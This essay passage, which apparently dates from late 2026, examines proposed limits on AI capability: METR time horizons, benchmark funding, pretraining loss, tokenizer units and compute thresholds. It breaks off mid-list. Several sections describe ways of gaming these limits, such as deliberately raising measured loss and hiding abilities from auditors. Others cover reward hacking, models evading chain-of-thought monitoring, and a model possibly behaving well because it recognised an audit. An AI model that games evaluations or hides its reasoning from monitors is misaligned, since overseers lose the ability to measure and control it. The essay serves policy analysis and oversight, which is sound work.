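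METR's task set has too few long tasks, and METR knows too little about how long they take people. When it enlarged the set in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and used estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to show whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of a rival at 20 hours.

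*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 stood, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could train on similar problems and noticeably raise its models' measured time horizon, possibly without intending to.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ceiling of 20 hours could therefore mean anything from about 9 to 46 hours.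 A limit on how fast horizons grow would be more reliable, though METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that would also affect the growth rate and that ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

METR said in the title of a November 2026 update that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that were more open-ended than those in the original set or would take people far longer. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's own researchers scored the proposals, because a computer can't check such work the way it checks code.

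The staff found none of the designs useful, but models had improved at this over the year. According to Newsroom America, METR rated older models "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". These ratings show progress, but they don't measure the distance between two models, which a lead rule with a margin requires. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

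OpenAI also reported that week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. A limit based on METR's original tasks would therefore apply sooner than one based on employees' tasks. A developer that wanted to delay the limit would argue that judgement and real work matter more than tidy programming exercises, and an independent expert might well argue the same.

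### Paying for a benchmark and seeing it first

Hard benchmarks are expensive, and the companies with the most money to fund them are the ones whose models will be tested. FrontierMath is the best-known example of a benchmark funded by a company whose models it tests. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes measurement as part of the same ecosystem as the technology, subject to the same competitive pressures.

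Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which its contract had prevented it from disclosing earlier. Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying.

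In January 2025, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI was preparing a separate set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch AI director, conceded that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors.

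The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had misused its access, though some readers took it as proof, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used far more computing power, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems.

OpenAI had good reason to want a high score in 2024, but under a restraint commitment the same access would help a developer that wanted a low one. The developer could run the problems in private, learn that its next model was about to pass the limit, and cut back on the training that helped most with those problems. It could also influence an index that counts every test by commissioning more tests in one field than in another, even without seeing the answers.

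Epoch AI's index also had funding from a developer. Google DeepMind paid for the work by Ho and colleagues and employed two of the five researchers. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses the funding and describes the index as an independent product over which Epoch AI has full rights. The code is public, so a critic can remove a benchmark, recalculate the index and see whether Gemini's position changes. Outside checks of that kind are much harder for FrontierMath, because its problems have to stay mostly secret to remain useful.

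### Standards bodies and legal definitions

If a law requires restraint above some level of capability, committees and legislatures make the important choices. JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Committee work is slow and mostly unpaid, so large employers can take on more of it than universities or charities can.

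OpenAI had earlier lobbied over the definitions in the Act itself. One draft would have treated some general-purpose AI systems, such as the company's GPT-3, as "high-risk", a category with heavy duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023. By then the European Parliament had approved a text that did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties.

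OpenAI made a documented request and later got the result it wanted. This doesn't establish that the request caused the result, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its comments.

The causal link is clearer in California. SB 1047, a 2024 state bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July, Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they changed it. It asked them to drop a proposed new regulator and to narrow the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, made both changes in August, but not all the others Anthropic wanted, and publicly credited the company. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the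 bill, and the governor vetoed it in September.

### Influence without proof of motive

These cases provide good evidence of influence. OpenAI owned most of a benchmark on which it advertised its results, and Anthropic obtained changes to a bill that would have regulated it. There is much weaker evidence that either company acted to escape scrutiny.

OpenAI had an ordinary reason to pay for difficult mathematics problems, because the existing ones were becoming too easy for its models. The secrecy is harder to defend, because it kept readers from allowing for a conflict of interest on the day they most needed to. OpenAI's argument about GPT-3 would have saved it money, but it had some merit, because the draft law mostly classified AI by use and a general-purpose model has no single use. Anthropic's requests reduced its legal exposure, but it ended up broadly favouring a law that would have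 bound it, which a company interested only in avoiding regulation had no need to do.

Anthropic's motive for redacting parts of METR's report on its research is just as hard to judge. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled much.

Internal messages would be the best evidence of motive, but outsiders rarely see them, and a company's behaviour over time is easier to observe. If a company defends one kind of test while that test makes it look weak, then switches when the rankings change, an innocent explanation becomes less likely. Anthropic now prefers capability tests as a shared limit and OpenAI prefers pretraining loss, so others can compare these public positions with what the companies say a year from now.

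A developer's motive matters less to someone designing a rule than to someone assigning blame. In the coding and science example, a developer that sincerely believes in equal weights gets the same exemption as one that worked out the result in advance.

### What developers know about testing

Developers have a serious reply, which is that they understand measurement better than anyone else and that excluding them would produce worse tests. They see new models months before the public does, so they know which benchmarks are about to saturate. They also know which tools and prompts get the best performance from a model. OpenAI could compare METR's tasks with its employees' real work only because it had both the models and the employees.

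Testing is also laborious. A full set of time-horizon measurements involves about 1,000 runs and, METR says, usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to choose suitable software, repair broken tasks, and look for reward hacks, where the model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. People who have watched models cheat during training will probably recognise more of these hacks. A committee without such people might choose a test that looks rigorous but mostly rewards cheating.

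The reply makes a convincing case for consulting developers, but a much weaker one for letting them own the answers or set the weights, because neither requires their expertise. A developer can explain that a benchmark is full of faulty questions without deciding whether science should count for 40% or 50%. Outsiders who have the data also contribute more than the reply suggests. For example, ErnestScribbler's reanalysis came from outside METR and used code written almost entirely by AI.

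Involving several developers would help with some choices. Companies with different strengths want different weights under a lead rule, so each has a reason to expose the others' self-serving arguments. But they have no such disagreement about a test that all their models pass, or about a margin wide enough for everyone, so they could agree on a rule that restrains none of them.

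## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

A limit on benchmark scores requires someone to choose the benchmarks, and developers have an interest in the choice. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, instead of benchmarks. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that loss would make a poor limit on its own. Both published figures that companies normally keep secret, so some of their claims can be checked.

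### How loss measures prediction

A language model divides text into tokens and, at each step, gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text of N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

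Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22. The loss is the negative of their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. This is about the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

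A lower loss means a better model, so developers who agree to a capability ceiling based on loss promise not to go below a set number.

### Pachocki's case for compression

A language model that predicts text better can also compress it into a smaller file, because a compression program can give shorter codes to the tokens the model rates as more likely. At a loss of 0.90 nats per token, 1,000 bytes of text split into 250 tokens would compress to about 41 bytes.

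To compress text it has never seen, a model has to learn regularities that hold beyond its training data. Someone who can predict the last line of a proof has probably followed the proof. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5* describes how the GPT-4.5 team came to treat pretraining as compression. It links the idea to Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction based on the shortest programs that reproduce the data.

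Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on very large amounts of data. He believes surprising new abilities emerge mainly from progress in compression. If he is right, pretraining loss has several advantages as a shared measure, according to 机器之心. It covers a wide range of abilities with one number, saturates less easily than a benchmark, and may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before they start reinforcement learning.

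OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. It uses private text because a model that has seen the test text can reproduce some of it from memory. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase "a very good held out", meaning text they know the model has not seen.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the pretraining loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month has a loss of 0.732. The perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1 in four years.

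Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's released models continued at the faster pace, they would enter that range in April 2027 and leave it in late May. At the earlier pace, they would have needed about three years to enter it. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, so progress may exceed even the faster pace.

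He concedes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be. The range is an extrapolation from past progress, which is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A falling loss is therefore a warning that new abilities are coming, but it doesn't indicate whether they will produce better proofs or better cyberattacks.

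### The proposed limits and the milestone

Pachocki asks other developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the new range, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses such a model. He also asks them to accept "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each limit only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

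His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and another AI system can check it for signs of bad behaviour. This monitoring works less well on a model that can do the same reasoning without writing it down.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki helped supervise, found that models with lower loss were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI therefore expects chain-of-thought monitoring, its main way of watching its models, to weaken as loss falls, which is why Pachocki ties the milestone to loss.

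Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki gave no first limit. Altman and Brockman didn't give one a week later either. Pachocki also didn't say who would decide whether developers had reached a milestone. A "successor" to today's monitors could be anything from a new product to a method that researchers have shown to work on a model trying to deceive them. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the proposal, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is.

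Pachocki himself acknowledged four problems. Loss is hard to compare across companies, it doesn't correspond to practical tests, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Loss on real text can never reach zero because some text is impossible to predict, such as an arbitrary name that a programmer gives to a file. A small fall near the minimum might matter more than a large one earlier.

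### Progress that loss leaves out

Kaplan agrees that developers should pace their work, and he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection, which is also the third problem Pachocki himself raises, is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

He backs this up by setting OpenAI's published losses beside the same models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's composite index.

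| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If developers had promised not to go below a loss of 0.89, the promise would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

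The comparison is a little unfair to loss as a measure, because GPT-4.5 had not had the intensive reasoning training that made o1 and o3 strong. With that training, it would presumably have scored higher. One could argue that a limit should apply to what a model might become, since anyone who has a strong pretrained model can add reinforcement learning later. But this argument works only if developers also limit the later training. Otherwise, models built on a weaker pretrained model will keep improving, as they did between GPT-4o and o3.

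Three versions of Claude Sonnet from 2024 and early 2025 also had different index scores despite nearly equal loss on Anthropic's code (all at 0.279). More recently, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower.

The best estimate of how much progress a cap would leave comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 such reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each one's pretrained version, corrected for differences in how the models divide text, and fitted an equation of this form:

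ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The number c, the rate at which the Epoch Capabilities Index rises among models with equal loss, was estimated at 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) would remain if loss stopped falling.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. Half is a reasonable guess but not a dependable one. None of the developers in his data was under a cap, and a capped developer would probably move staff and chips into reinforcement learning and improve faster than 6.9 points a year. On the other hand, that figure may be too high, because open-weight developers often train on the output of stronger closed models, so some of their progress at a fixed loss may depend on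 another developer's pretraining.

The relationship between loss and capability has also changed over time. According to METR's analysis, as 机器之心 reports it, OpenAI's loss has been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without an equal acceleration in the Epoch index. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, although OpenAI's models improved enormously. A limit on loss would have restrained OpenAI very little in those years, but it could restrain the company a good deal now.

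### How easily a developer could worsen its own loss

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game a limit on loss with almost no downside, because customers never see the loss. 机器之心 lists several of the methods he has in mind. One is to change the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes after each batch of text. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could reduce it less, finish with a higher loss, and recover the difference in later training. It could also train the model partly on another goal, such as repairing damaged passages, or measure the loss on text formatted differently from the training data. Kaplan thinks a developer could do any of these without weakening the finished model. Each method also has legitimate uses, so a company might use one without intending to cheat.

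Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a cruder example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite.

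A developer could do much the same thing less conspicuously by making the model give one token in every hundred a probability 1,000 times lower than it should. Each of those tokens would add ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the total loss, raising the average by 0.069. A model with a true loss of 0.69, inside the range that worries Pachocki, would then have a measured loss of 0.76, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor who saw the loss for each token, rather than only the average, would notice that a small fraction of tokens caused the increase.

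David Manheim, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the variants of Goodhart's law, discussed whether developers could game pretraining loss with Stein-Perlman under Manheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Stein-Perlman thought it must be easy to "increase perplexity but only trivially hurt capabilities you care about". Manheim replied that a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most plausible metrics, but agreed that a developer could trivially game it by deliberately sabotaging the loss on a particular dataset.

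Manheim and Stein-Perlman are partly talking about moving loss in different directions. Lowering loss on text that a model has never seen is hard unless the model predicts better, so a company would struggle to use loss to exaggerate its progress. Raising loss is much easier, and a company trying to stay within a limit would have a reason to do it. Manheim's point supports loss as a good measure for a company that wants the truth about its own models, but Stein-Perlman has the better argument on whether it would work as a limit.

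Larsen and colleagues take a position between the two. They would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch the worst cases, but worry that nobody will be able to say what counts as gaming. For example, a developer that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once may have found a better method, a way to make the usual loss meaningless, or both.

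Mowshowitz also partly defends the measure. He sees two obvious flaws: it covers only pretraining, and its scores can't be compared across model families. He still finds it highly useful, and thinks the trend within one company's models matters first. Most flaws in a measurement cancel out when the same company applies it the same way every time.

Tracking one company's pretraining loss won't reliably expose gaming, however. OpenAI's products kept improving for almost three years after its loss stopped falling. That pattern could suggest gaming, but the cause was innocent: reinforcement learning had succeeded.

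### Whether a cap would make training riskier

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss might do harm even if everyone respected it. Developers would build smaller, cheaper pretrained models and train them with much more reinforcement learning. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

He considers heavy reinforcement learning the more dangerous method. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and reward rules. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, a model can learn to maximise the score instead of doing the job, and more training strengthens the habit. Kaplan links some recent incidents of bad behaviour to faulty environments. In Anthropic's experience, stronger pretrained models tend to generalise better from training in good behaviour.

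机器之心 reports evidence for this from four models that went through later training as one batch. Anthropic ran an automated audit that scores misaligned behaviour; lower scores are better.

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretrained model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve steadily as the pretrained models get stronger. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. The comparison also covers only four models, and it doesn't quite test the effect of a cap. That would require two models of equal ability, one with strong pretraining and light reinforcement learning and the other with weak pretraining and heavy reinforcement learning.

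Pachocki's concern about unwritten reasoning counts against Kaplan here. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. Changes to a model's architecture can raise this ability further, so a limit on loss would miss some of the increase.

Kaplan accepts that the effect exists, but replies that better pretraining will also improve the models used as monitors, and that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped would be the greater risk. The OpenAI study gives him some support. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought, which is another way monitoring can fail. Both kinds of training seem to make models harder to monitor,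 and no published experiment shows which has the larger effect for the same gain in ability.

Under a limit on loss, developers could also keep looking for better training methods, and would have a strong reason to. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that a company has discovered but not yet used. If the limit ended or a company broke it, capability could jump most of the way back to its old trend. Anyone who stole the methods could use them without waiting for the limit to end.

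They support the limit anyway. They think an overhang would make the limit worse than no limit only if the faster progress later outweighed the time gained now, and developers might lift the limit gradually or never. They treat the limit's failure to cover reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits. They admit that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to serve its main purpose.

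### Kaplan's alternative

When Mowshowitz wrote on November 30, he complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete metric. Four days later Kaplan proposed using several together. Developers would keep loss as an early warning and add these measures:

- a composite index such as the ECI, applied after all training
- internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
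- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans still take part in it

Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to have access similar to what employees have, and he supports a pause before a company uses a new model in its own research. According to oaoage, he plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers, and he describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

This set of measures covers what loss leaves out. A developer that moved its effort into reinforcement learning would still see its index score rise, and one that deliberately worsened its loss would gain nothing on the other measures. But each measure has weaknesses. For example, an index depends on which benchmarks are chosen, and estimating the pace of research requires judgement.

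Kaplan's set of measures is also harder to turn into a rule, because somebody has to decide whether to stop if loss and the index both stay below their limits but AI is doing most of the research. Neither 机器之心 nor oaoage reports a threshold for any of the measures. Pachocki gave no limit either, but with one number, negotiators would at least know what they had to agree on.

### Tokens, bytes and private text

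Even developers who accepted loss as the measure couldn't just agree on a number, because loss is an average per token and companies use different tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens).

Suppose developers A and B test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 250 | 0.90 | 225 | 0.225 |
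| Developer B | 300 | 0.75 | 225 | 0.225 |

The models are equally good, since their total losses are the same and both would compress the text to the same size. B's tokens are shorter, and each one is easier to predict. If developers had promised not to go below a loss of 0.80 per token, they would have broken the promise with B, while A would still be well above the limit.

Manheim raised this problem on the day Pachocki published. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit than they were. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Manheim was not entirely satisfied, because he felt that people seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why the rule had to change to be fair.

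The employees were right about the arithmetic. One divides the total by the number of bytes:

loss per byte = loss per token × tokens ÷ bytes

Dividing the result by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to the more familiar bits per byte, giving 0.325 for both developers. The correction also removes an easy way to game the limit. If a developer's total loss is 180 over 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.72. By switching to longer tokens and using only 225, it could raise its loss per token to 0.80 with a model that compresses just as well. Its loss per byte would be 0.18 in both cases.

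Tokenizers may distort even OpenAI's own trend. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct its figures for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer needed, say, 4% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.868 in GPT-4's units. The improvement since GPT-4 would then be about 0.042 instead of 0.006, and part of the long flat stretch in OpenAI's figures would come from the change of units.

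OpenAI and Anthropic also test on different text, and measuring loss per byte doesn't correct for that. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that loss varies with the dataset as well as the tokenizer. Repetitive code that follows strict conventions is easier to predict than varied code. The losses that OpenAI reports for its best internal model (0.732) and Anthropic reports for its own (0.225) therefore don't show that Anthropic's model is three times better. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units.

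Neither company can easily hand over its test text, because the code is a trade secret and future models might train on it if it circulated. Larsen and colleagues think a trusted third party could quite easily assemble a shared dataset. Ivanov did something similar with text published after all his models' training data ended, including web pages and code. The choice of text made little difference to his main result. This eases the worry of the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspected that testing on code exaggerates OpenAI's recent progress because newer models train on more of it.

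The text, however, has to be newer than the training data of every model in the comparison, so the third party would need a new set every few months and would have to retest older models on it to keep scores comparable. Each company would also have to run its unreleased pretrained models on the shared text and report the results honestly, or let someone else run the tests.

### Which company each measure would hold back

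Each company has criticised or passed over the measure the other prefers, so each may prefer the one that would restrain its rival.

If a composite index set the limit, Anthropic would probably have to stop first, because its best released model leads OpenAI's by three points on AECI. A ceiling at 178 would have stopped Claude Fable 5.2 and allowed GPT-6.2 Astra. That lead is uncertain, but self-interest would be an odd reason for Anthropic to favour an index when its own version ranks its model above OpenAI's.

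Anthropic's shorter tokens would again cause it to reach an uncorrected limit on loss per token sooner than it should. This is some reason to suspect OpenAI's proposal, but a weak one, since OpenAI's staff accepted the correction within hours.

With a corrected limit, the published figures can't settle the matter. Comparing how much each company's loss fell over time can mislead, as can comparing the levels. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.170 from o3 in April 2025 to its internal model of November 2026, while Anthropic's fell by 0.054 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to its November 2026 model. These figures make OpenAI seem to have improved three times as much, but the percentage falls, which cancel a constant difference in units, are almost identical, at 18.8% for OpenAI and 19.4% for Anthropic.

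Even the percentage falls in loss depend on the text used to measure them. If half of OpenAI's loss came from details that no model could predict, but only a quarter of Anthropic's did, the same percentage fall would mean more progress at OpenAI. Starting from GPT-4.5 instead of o3 would also reduce OpenAI's figure to 16.4%. One can conclude only that both companies have made large gains in pretraining since early 2025. Outsiders can't tell what loss on Anthropic's code would correspond to 0.70 on OpenAI's, or which company is closer to that level.

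A limit is also a bigger sacrifice for a company that was relying on the kind of progress the limit stops. OpenAI's loss has fallen quickly in 2026, and its internal model is only 0.032 above 0.70, or about ten weeks away at the recent pace, so a limit at 0.70 would be a real sacrifice. A limit at 0.60 would probably not constrain it for a long time. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model until at least January, so a limit that lasted only until then would require it to give up little more than it already has.

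Both companies could clear up much of this by running their pretrained models on the same unseen text and publishing the loss per byte. Kaplan has offered to share data, and OpenAI's staff say the adjustment is easy, but so far each company has published its losses only on its own code.

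## Limits on computing power and waiting periods

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on private text that outsiders can't see. Computing power and time look easier to agree on, because anyone with the right records can count the chips used in a training run or the days since it ended. A developer also can't lower either number by testing its model carelessly. But people want these limits only to restrain dangerous capability, and the capability a developer can get from the same computing power and time keeps changing.

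### Training thresholds in law

Laws usually measure computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common estimate for pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that much text, a model with 200 billion parameters would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's threshold and below the American ones.

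| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety tests |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
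| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws forbids developers from passing the threshold. In the EU, passing it only creates a presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has such capabilities. Caputo nevertheless expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited resources and needs some cutoff to decide which models to look at.

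*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the usual reasons for regulating by compute: it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Early measurement is an advantage over benchmarks because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before the run starts, but learns the model's benchmark scores only once the model exists.

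### Frontier models below the threshold

A threshold fixed in operations permits more capability every year, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ the year after that. To keep covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year.

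Training after pretraining causes a second problem. In January 2025, when reasoning models were new, Caputo doubted that the EU's threshold would capture the source of their abilities unless regulators stretched the phrase "cumulative compute" quite far. California's law deals with part of this by counting reinforcement learning and other later training. But a training threshold doesn't cover the compute a model uses while working on a task, and AISI's tests showed that the same model can complete much longer tasks when it can use more tokens.

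In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, gave the clearest evidence so far that these thresholds are outdated. He wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used far fewer.

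Kaplan says that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶, even with no limit on the speed of its research. If he is right, that developer would lose nothing under a hard ceiling at 10²⁶.

McCandlish's statement shows a gap in the measure, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic gamed it. Every developer wants to train models more cheaply, with or without a threshold. Anthropic also volunteered the information, and since June it has asked for the threshold in American law to be lowered to 10²⁵, which would bring at least some of its models back under the rules. A company trying to avoid the rules would have kept quiet and defended the higher threshold.

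David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, sees a different motive. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that he accuses Anthropic of lobbying for a definition that would burden its smaller competitors. He says real frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would be only 1% of that. Anthropic's definition also adds up compute across all stages of training, so Sacks argues that a start-up that modifies someone else's 10²⁵ model would have to take on all the duties.

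His figure for the frontier is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement, which implies that most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that amount. His point about start-ups is more convincing. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses models at the frontier, while a cumulative threshold of 10²⁵ can catch a small company that has added very little to an older model. Both mistakes happen because a count of operations doesn't measure how well the developer used them.

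Some people would cap training compute instead of using it only to trigger paperwork requirements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and tracking AI chips to verify compliance. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The ban makes sense given Kaplan's point about algorithms, because a cap on training runs alone would leave developers free to get more from each run by improving their algorithms. Enforcing the ban would be much harder than counting chips, because it would require judging what a piece of research is for.

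### A cap on research compute

Kaplan thinks the size of a single training run has become a poor guide to capability, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A limit on the total compute a company uses for research would therefore be harder to evade through one efficient training run.

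Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a plan for such a limit on November 17. Companies would cap the share of their compute that goes to capabilities research and move the rest to customers and safety work. The plan has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, with the hours it took, the type of chip, who started it, and the code or data involved. For work done by AI models, it also records which model did the work and whether the results feed into training.
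2. **Classification.** Staff and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. They convert different chips into a common unit and estimate how much compute stood idle.
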